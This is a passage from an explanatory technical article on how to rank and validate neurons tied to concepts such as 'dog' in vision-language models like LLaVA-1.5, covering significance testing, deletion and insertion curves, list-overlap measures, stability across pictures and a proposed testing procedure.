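$$p_i=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ s_i^{(b)}\ge s_i\}}{B+1}.$$

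The symbol # counts the replacement pictures on which the neuron scores at least as high as on the dog picture. With 999 such pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If none of the 352,256 neurons in LLaVA-1.5 were related to dogs, about 352 would still reach that value by chance. A list of all neurons with $p\le0.001$ could therefore contain hundreds of false positives.

One remedy is to record the highest score of any neuron on each replacement picture and keep only neurons that exceed 95% of these maxima. This limits the chance of even one false positive to about 5%, and a few hundred pictures are enough. But generally active neurons could set most of the maxima and make the threshold too strict for the others. To prevent this, the researcher can first subtract each neuron's average score over the replacement pictures from its scores and divide by its standard deviation.

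Which neurons make the list also depends on the replacement pictures. If these pictures all show bridges, neurons that respond to any animal will pass, whereas pictures of wolves and cats would exclude many of them. An unimportant neuron can also easily pass the test, for example if it adds only 0.01 to the logit of "dog" on the dog picture but reliably adds nothing on the others.

Cao and colleagues compared whole sets of units, rather than individual neurons, with chance. They chose 50 target units at random and removed the top 10, 30 or 50 units for each. They counted how many of the 50 patches that most activated the target stayed in its top 50, then repeated this with 100 random sets of the same size. Few of the random sets had a larger effect than the top units, and the differences in those cases were negligible. The top units generally had a larger effect than the random sets at all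 three sizes, so the result supports the ranking but doesn't help to choose between 10, 30 and 50.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Instead of fixing $k$ in advance, researchers can measure the effect of the top $k$ neurons for many values of $k$. For a *deletion curve*, they replace the activations of the top $k$ neurons and record the drop in an output measure $m$, such as the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "goat":

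$$D(k)=m(\text{dog run})-m(\text{dog run with the top } k \text{ replaced}).$$

An *insertion curve* starts from a run on a goat and restores the top $k$ neurons to their values from the dog run:

$$I(k)=m(\text{goat run with the top } k \text{ restored})-m(\text{goat run}).$$

The list can end at the smallest $k$ that reaches, say, 90% of the curve's highest value. Not every $k$ needs to be tested. Ten values from 1 to 1,000 (1, 2, 5, 10 and so on) require ten runs per picture for each curve, plus the two unmodified runs.

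Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top $k$ entries of a word's vector toward the typical values for a different grammatical form and checked which word M-BERT then predicted. They counted how often the prediction was wrong and how often it was the same word in a different form, such as "made" for "makes". Changes of form became more frequent as $k$ rose to a saturation point, then levelled off or fell slightly, while errors in general kept increasing. Beyond that point, shifting more entries damaged the prediction without changing the grammatical attribute any further.

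For gender in Spanish, the ranking by difference between average values reached saturation at 50 entries in layer 2, 30 in layer 7 and 60 in layer 12. The bell-curve ranking reached it at 80, 50 and 110 entries in the same layers. A single cutoff would have been too short for some of these cases and too long for others.

The saturation point also depends on how the researchers define and measure it. Antverg and Belinkov placed it where the figure grew by less than 5% at two consecutive steps. Smaller steps in $k$ produce smaller increases, so the same curve can appear to saturate earlier.

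The type of intervention matters even more. Shifting the top 50 entries for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of the predictions wrong, and 37% were the right word in the wrong form. Setting the same 50 entries to zero made only 1% wrong, with none in the wrong form. In most tests, setting about 400 of the 768 entries in layer 2 to zero didn't affect the output. A deletion curve made by setting entries to zero would therefore have led to a far larger cutoff, or none at all.

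In LLaVA, redundancy and self-repair could similarly keep a deletion curve flat until many neurons are removed. The curve could also jump if the list includes the five neurons that disabled the model in Lu and colleagues' experiment. A second curve for unrelated words would reveal this. An insertion curve can stay flat if "dog" depends on many neurons acting together. When the two curves suggest very different cutoffs, reporting both is better than averaging them.

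### Choices before the cutoff

The same cutoff can keep different neurons depending on whether they are ranked across all layers or within each layer. Pan and colleagues rank all layers together, while Cao and colleagues select units from one layer at a time. In LLaVA's ranking for "surface", the top five neurons are in five different layers, so each also ranks first in its own layer. Keeping the top neuron of every layer would return these five and 35 others, none of which scores more than 0.438. Ranking by layer helps find neurons in early layers that a pooled DLA ranking tends to miss, but it also includes neurons from layers that contribute almost nothing to the word.

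The treatment of negative scores also affects which neurons make the list. Pan and colleagues sort by signed score, whereas Cao and colleagues sort by absolute value. If the invented list for "dog" also contained neurons with scores of −1.8 and −1.3, sorting by absolute value would put both in the top five and push out the neurons with 1.20 and 1.15. Wang, Lee and Qi's formula takes absolute values before averaging, so its scores are never negative. Their list can therefore include a unit that counts against "mammal" without its score showing this.

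A list of top neurons can also describe either one picture, as Pan and colleagues' lists do, or many. Combining their top-five lists for "dog" from 100 pictures could give anywhere from 5 to 500 neurons, depending on how much the lists overlap. Averaging the scores across pictures before choosing the top five always gives five neurons, but may leave out one that matters only for puppies or for dogs in water. Comparing two studies' top five neurons for "dog" therefore requires knowing whether each list comes from one picture or from an average over many.

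## Testing whether a ranking is reliable

A ranking can be reliable in three senses. It has *stability* if repeating it with other pictures, other prompts or more data gives the same neurons. It has *agreement* if a different scoring method gives the same neurons. It has *validity* if the neurons have the effect the ranking implies on pictures not used to choose them. For "dog", that means changing the neurons makes the model less likely to write "dog" about new pictures of dogs.

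A ranking can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Sorting neurons only by their projection on "dog" gives the same list for every picture, so the ranking is stable, but many neurons on the list may be inactive when the model outputs "dog". Direct logit attribution and zero ablation can agree on a neuron that is active on every picture because both overrate such neurons. And if fifty interchangeable neurons promote "dog", the top five can change from picture to picture even though each list is valid.

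### Comparing two lists

Let $A$ and $B$ be two lists of $k$ neurons each. The overlap ratio $o$ is the share of one list that also appears in the other. Jaccard overlap $J$ divides the shared neurons by all neurons in either list:

$$o=\frac{|A\cap B|}{k},\qquad J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{o}{2-o}.$$

Two top-five lists that differ in one neuron share four neurons and contain six distinct neurons in total, so their overlap ratio is 0.80 (4/5) and their Jaccard overlap is 0.67 (4/6). Papers call both measures "overlap", which makes it easy to mistake one for the other when comparing results.

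The overlap expected by chance depends on the length of the lists. If each list is a random selection of a share $f$ of all neurons, the expected overlap ratio is $f$ and the expected Jaccard overlap is about $f/(2-f)$. For two lists of 100 from the 352,256 neurons of the 7B LLaVA-1.5, the expected ratio is 0.03%. If each list contains 30% of a model's neurons, the expected Jaccard overlap is 0.18.

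Spearman correlation compares the positions of all $n$ neurons in two complete rankings. If neuron $i$ moves by $d_i$ places and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

$\rho$ is a poor measure for short lists. If the top five neurons in LLaVA-1.5 change places with those ranked 1,001 to 1,005, the old and new top-five lists have no neurons in common, but $\rho$ is only about one part in a billion below 1. Researchers also can't apply $\rho$ directly to two lists they have already cut, because the lists don't contain the same neurons.

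*Rank-biased overlap* works on lists with different members and gives more weight to the top. It computes the overlap ratio $o_d$ of the first $d$ neurons at every depth and takes a weighted average. The original definition covers rankings of unlimited length. For lists of length $k$, one can stop at $k$ and divide by the total weight:

$$\mathrm{RBO}_k=\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,o_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}} .$$

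The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the first few places. The table compares three lists with the list A, B, C, D, E.

| Second list | Overlap ratio | Jaccard overlap | Rank-biased overlap ($p=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, F | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| F, B, C, D, E | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Rank-biased overlap suits a claim about the top-ranked neuron. Simpler measures are better for a claim about a set of neurons that researchers will ablate together, because the order within the set doesn't matter.

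### Shuffling the image tokens

Pan and colleagues tested stability by shuffling the image tokens before they entered the language model. They then generated a new caption, ranked the neurons again and computed the overlap ratio for the top 10, 100 and 1,000. Direct logit attribution (DLA) kept more of its neurons than the gradient method. They show the ratios in a chart without giving the numbers.

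In the published top-four lists for LLaVA, 18 of the 24 nouns kept the same four neurons after shuffling, and the average overlap ratio was 0.92. Whether a list changed depended a good deal on the text before the noun. In 18 cases, the new caption was identical to the old one up to the noun, and 16 of those lists stayed the same. In two more cases only a comma had moved, and neither list changed. The wording before the other four nouns ("vegetables", "doorway", "brick" and "wall") was different, and each of their lists lost at least one neuron.

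That is a small sample, and a shuffle that disturbs the model enough to change its wording may also disturb the neurons directly. Still, it is a reason to hold the caption fixed. Pan and colleagues instead let the model write a new caption and counted only words that appeared in both captions, so a word that disappeared after shuffling couldn't lower the result.

Shuffling the image tokens also preserves all the visual information. The image encoder has already processed the picture in its normal order, so a token that described the dog's head still does after it moves. In InstructBLIP, each of the 32 image tokens can contain information from the whole picture, so reordering them doesn't rearrange parts of the picture. The test therefore shows that the ranking is fairly insensitive to token order, but not that it depends on what is in the picture, since a ranking unaffected by the picture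 would score 100%.

### The same word in different pictures

For their second test, Pan and colleagues took 12 common words, including "dog", "sky" and "house". For each word they randomly chose $N$ pictures containing the concept, ranked the neurons separately for each picture, and computed the share of the top $k$ that appeared on every list:

$$C_N=\frac{|S^1_k\cap S^2_k\cap\dots\cap S^N_k|}{k}.$$

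The main results are for the top 100 neurons in five pictures.

| Model | DLA | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | over 20% | mainly under 10% |
| InstructBLIP | mostly over 40% | mainly under 30% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | mostly over 40% | mainly under 20% |

Five random lists of 100 would practically never have a single neuron in common, so all of these figures are far above that level. They are also stricter than they look, because a neuron that misses one list out of five doesn't count. Suppose every neuron on the first list has the same chance $q$ of returning in each further picture, independently of the others. The share on all five lists is then $q^4$, and

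$$q=0.20^{1/4}\approx 0.67 .$$

A result of 20% across five pictures corresponds to a recurrence of about 67% for each additional picture, and 40% corresponds to about 80%. The gradient method's 10% in LLaVA corresponds to 56%, so the difference between the two methods looks much smaller when expressed per picture.

The assumption that all neurons are equally likely to return is probably wrong. If the same 20 neurons appeared on all five lists and the other 80 on each list appeared on no other, the share on all five would also be 20%, but any two lists would share only those 20 neurons. At the other extreme, the lists could share 80 neurons per pair on average and still have only 20 common to all five. Reporting the overlap for every pair of pictures would distinguish these cases.

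Pan and colleagues repeated the test for the same words and models with two, three, four and five pictures and with lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons. They again give the results as bar charts without numbers. If every neuron had a 67% chance of returning with each added picture, the share common to all pictures would be 67% for two pictures, 45% for three, 30% for four and 20% for five. If some neurons always returned, the share would fall at first and then level off. Results for different numbers of pictures therefore cannot be compared directly, even when $k$ is the same.

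Some neurons rank highly for the same noun in different pictures. Five nouns occur in more than one of the LLaVA pictures for which Pan and colleagues list neurons. L28.U11440 ranks first for "flowers" in all three pictures where that noun occurs, which show a plant in a greenhouse, a flowering tree and a book cover. "Man", "plant" and "wall" each have the same top neuron in two pictures, but the top neuron for "table" differs between pictures. The top-four lists for "flowers" in the greenhouse and flowering tree pictures share three neurons, an overlap ratio of 0.75.

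### Overlap without visual evidence

Pan and colleagues take these results as evidence that the neurons respond consistently to the same concept in different pictures. But one factor in the DLA score, the neuron's projection on "dog", is the same in every picture, so it makes the lists overlap even if the activations have nothing to do with dogs.

An extreme example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each neuron is active on a random two-thirds of pictures, whatever they show, and always has the same activation when active. The top 100 for "dog" in any picture are then the active neurons with the largest projections, which come from roughly the top 150 projections in the model. A neuron on one picture's list has about a two-thirds chance of being on another's. The share common to five lists is about $(2/3)^4$, or 20%, roughly the level in LLaVA. If neurons were active on 80% of pictures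 instead, the share would be about 40%, as in the other two models.

This example shows that shares of 20% or 40% can arise even when no neuron responds to the content of the picture. LLaVA's neurons may behave differently, because real activations vary in size, which would reduce the overlap.

The fixed factor also complicates the comparison with the gradient method, because a gradient changes with the picture and the text. The image patch that gives a neuron its highest score can change with them too. The gradient method could therefore have a lower overlap even if the neurons it selects respond to dogs just as consistently.

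A baseline made from weights and average activations alone would help to settle the matter. It would rank neurons by

$$b_i(t)=\bar a_i\,(w_i\cdot u_t),$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation just before nouns in captions of pictures that don't contain the concept. This formula includes no information from any picture of a dog. Its list for "dog" is always the same, so the list's own overlap across pictures is 100% and tells us nothing. The useful number is how much of it appears in the ordinary DLA list for each picture of a dog.

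If the baseline's top 100 typically shares 67 neurons with a dog picture's top 100, a recurrence of 67% between dog pictures is no evidence that these neurons respond to dogs. If it shares only ten, most of the recurrence must come from activations that differ when the model is about to write "dog". The text may still cause that difference, since the captions all begin with "An image of" and the noun often follows the same short words. Keeping the caption and replacing the picture would separate the effect of the text from that of the picture.

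Pan and colleagues don't report this baseline, but their lists suggest it would contain some of the same neurons. L39.U212, for instance, seems to be active in many contexts, so it should have a high average activation and tend to rank high in the baseline for any word it favours.

Subtracting the same average from a neuron's activation can also improve the score. The score becomes $(a_i-\bar a_i)(w_i\cdot u_t)$, which counts only the activation beyond the neuron's usual level. For last-layer neurons, this gives the same score as mean ablation with the normalization scale fixed.

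### How much data a stable ranking needs

The most detailed figures on data requirements come from text-only models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B on Python programming problems. Their score measures how far a neuron's addition to the residual stream points in the same direction as its layer's whole output. They average this over token positions and subtract a margin for uncertainty, so a neuron whose contribution varies a lot ranks lower. Unlike DLA, the score doesn't involve a target word.

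They ranked the neurons using 10 to 300 problems and compared each ranking with the one from all 378. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap for feed-forward neurons, selected separately in each layer.

| Problems used | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

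For the top 1% (about 97 neurons per layer), 0.58 means the two lists share 73% of their neurons, and 0.82 means they share 90%. Each comparison is with a ranking that includes the smaller sample, so at 300 problems, four-fifths of the data are the same by design. Two separate samples of 10 or 100 problems would probably agree less, because they would have no problems in common and both rankings would be noisy. The experiment also used only one random ordering of the problems, so it doesn't show how much these numbers vary.

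The sample sizes don't apply directly to pictures either. The 378 problems produced 98,560 token positions, or about 260 per problem, so even ten problems yielded about 2,600 activations per neuron. Ten pictures of dogs yield ten per neuron for DLA if each caption mentions the dog once.

In another test, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons using only the first token of each answer, which left 378 observations. Setting the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer to zero then lowered accuracy on the programming problems from 82% to 70%. With the ranking from all generated tokens, accuracy fell to 3%. Both versions excluded neurons that also ranked high on general text. The number of observations may not be the only reason for the difference, because the first token of an answer may be unusually uninformative. But it would be unwise to assume that ten or twenty pictures are enough for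 a reliable ranking.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared neuron rankings from 8 and 128 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B. Its "neurons" are rows of weight matrices, including those in attention layers. Each ranking was used to select 30% of the rows for removal. With layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the model's output score backward through the layers, the two selections had a Jaccard overlap of 0.635. With integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a path from a zero input to the real one, the overlap was 0.756.

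The Spearman correlations for the same two methods were 0.913 and 0.965, so more than a fifth of the selected rows could change even when the correlation was above 0.9. A ranking by average activation was more stable than either method, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.934, although it ignores the model's output. The eight samples were again part of the 128. The chance level for selections this large is 0.18, so these overlaps can't be compared directly with those for a top 1%.

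### Agreement between methods

Researchers compared ranking methods on text-only models before there was much work on multimodal ones. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) used six methods to rank neurons for grammatical and semantic concepts in three models. They report that the best-performing methods share more than 60% of their top neurons.

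Their results for parts of speech in BERT, a text-only model, seem to show less agreement between methods. They took lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons from three layers and computed each method's average Jaccard overlap with the others. The highest average was 0.269, which corresponds to lists that share about 42% of their neurons. It came from a method that ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation on words with the concept and on other words. The lowest average was 0.086, and a random selection scored 0.021. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the averages include each method's overlap with the weaker methods.

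Fan and colleagues propose that neurons found by several methods are more informative, and they score methods by a form of voting. This is a sensible way to choose candidates for further tests, but three of the six methods train a linear classifier and differ only in the penalty they put on its weights, so they can make the same mistakes.

The same caution applies to image-captioning models. DLA and the log-probability score both use a neuron's activation and its projection on the word, so they should agree on many neurons whether or not those neurons matter. Agreement between DLA and an image contrast would be stronger evidence, because the contrast doesn't use the neurons' write vectors. Disagreement is harder to interpret, as with the three answers for "kite".

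Fan and colleagues also show that a classifier trained on the selected neurons' activations is a weak test of validity, because random neurons can do almost as well. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 95% to 98% with 100 neurons chosen by four of the methods and 92% with 100 random neurons. With 30 neurons, the gap was wider, at 91% to 95% for the chosen neurons and 81% for random ones.

### Neurons with more than one role

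A ranking for one word doesn't show what else the neurons in it do. In Pan and colleagues' examples, L23.U8551 is among the top four neurons for "plate", "meat" and "vegetables" in the same picture. L25.U5542 ranks first for "grass" in the picture of the red motorcycle and third for "field" in the picture of the flowering tree. These neurons may have a broader role, related to food or vegetation for example, or they may take part in several unrelated processes.

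The same neurons can reliably rank near the top for several concepts without being specific to any of them. A table of scores with one row per neuron and one column per concept shows this better than a separate list for each concept. The columns should include closely related concepts as well as unrelated ones.

A neuron could also have different roles in different activation ranges, but most rankings are based on the assumption that more activation means more of the concept. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 2 on pictures of dogs, near 5 on pictures of wolves and near 0 on everything else, and that later layers use the difference to choose between the words "dog" and "wolf". Setting the activation to 0 on a picture of a dog could lower the logit of "dog", but so could raising it to 5. A score based on only one of these interventions would miss the effect of the other. The gradient of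 the "dog" logit could even be close to zero at 2, because the logit is near its peak there.

Averaging can hide a neuron's role too. If its activation is +3 on close-ups of dogs and −3 on dogs in the distance, its average activation is zero, and so is its average DLA score. Plotting the activations for each concept would reveal both problems. To test for ranges directly, a researcher can set the neuron to a series of values on the same picture and record the logits of "dog" and "wolf" at each value.

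If the ranges are real, ablating the neuron only when its activation is near 2 should affect the model's output for dogs but not for wolves, while ablating it everywhere would affect both. The neuron's rank for "dog" would then be incomplete without the activation range, and two studies using different mixtures of pictures could both correctly give the same neuron very different ranks.

### A testing procedure

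The following procedure applies these checks to the concept "dog" in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The numbers are examples, and suitable values depend on how much the results vary.

1. **Divide the pictures before scoring anything.** Use 200 pictures of dogs to select neurons and another 200 to test them. Keep photographs of the same dog or scene in the same group. Collect test pictures of cats, wolves, horses and a few unrelated objects as well.

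2. **Screen with DLA.** Fix the caption text up to the noun, compute centred scores and average them over the selection pictures. Keep the 300 highest-scoring neurons and the 100 lowest-scoring ones, which may suppress the word. Add 100 from a gradient ranking, because DLA tends to miss early neurons. Rank the neurons by the weights-and-averages baseline too, and record how many candidates it would also have selected.

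3. **Ablate the candidates singly and jointly.** Replace each activation with its average or with its value from a matched picture of another animal, and measure the change in the logit of "dog" minus the logit of that animal. For 500 candidates and 200 pictures, this takes 100,000 runs, or about 83 minutes at a twentieth of a second each. Use the results to put the candidates in a final order, then ablate the top 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on together. A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects suggests redundancy, and a smaller one suggests that the neurons depend on one another or act along the same route.

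4. **Compare each set with activation-matched controls.** For every selected neuron, choose another in the same layer with a similar activation before the noun, since inactive neurons make ablation look harmless. The replacement should also change the residual stream by a similar amount, which is $|a-\tilde a|$ times the length of the write vector. Draw 100 control sets in this way rather than one, so that the selected set has a distribution to be compared with.

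5. **Test the fixed list on new pictures and other concepts.** Don't rank again at this stage. Measure the loss for "dog" on the unused pictures of dogs, and the loss for "cat", "wolf" and "horse" on pictures of those animals. Generate some complete captions as well, since a model that can no longer write coherently will also stop mentioning dogs.

6. **Report a range of list lengths, with intervals.** Give the effect of the selected neurons and of the controls at each length, including lengths at which the result is disappointing.

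The *RACE* experiments show how much the last step can matter. Wang and colleagues set different shares of each layer's feed-forward neurons to zero and measured accuracy both on the programming problems they had used to rank the neurons and on a separate set.

| Neurons removed per layer | Problems used for ranking | Separate problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.10% | 75.9% | 82.9% |
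| 0.25% | 64.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.50% | 59.3% | 40.2% |
| 1.00% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

A study that stopped at 0.10% would find almost no effect on new problems, and one that tested only 1% would find that the model could solve hardly any, so neither would show how the effect grows. The experiment is text-only and concerns a broad skill. A single noun may need far fewer neurons, but how the effect grows would be just as unpredictable.

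Intervals for the effect of a fixed list are easy to compute. A researcher draws 200 test pictures at random from the 200 available, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average effect. The middle 95% of a thousand such averages forms an approximate 95% interval. The researcher has to draw whole pictures because several nouns from one picture don't count as independent observations. In the shuffling examples, the lists for 18 of the 24 nouns were unchanged. If the nouns were independent, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 55% to 88%, but they come from only five pictures, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

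To measure stability, it is better to divide the selection pictures into random halves, rank the neurons on each half separately and compare the lists. Two samples drawn with repeats would share many pictures, which would make the lists look too similar. Repeating the split 100 times gives a typical overlap and shows how often each neuron makes the list. If a neuron is in the top 20 in 95% of the halves, there is a good case for naming it. If the membership keeps changing but ablating the top 20 together reliably lowers the score for "dog" on new pictures, the evidence supports a claim about the group, and naming its current first member as the dog neuron would be misleading.
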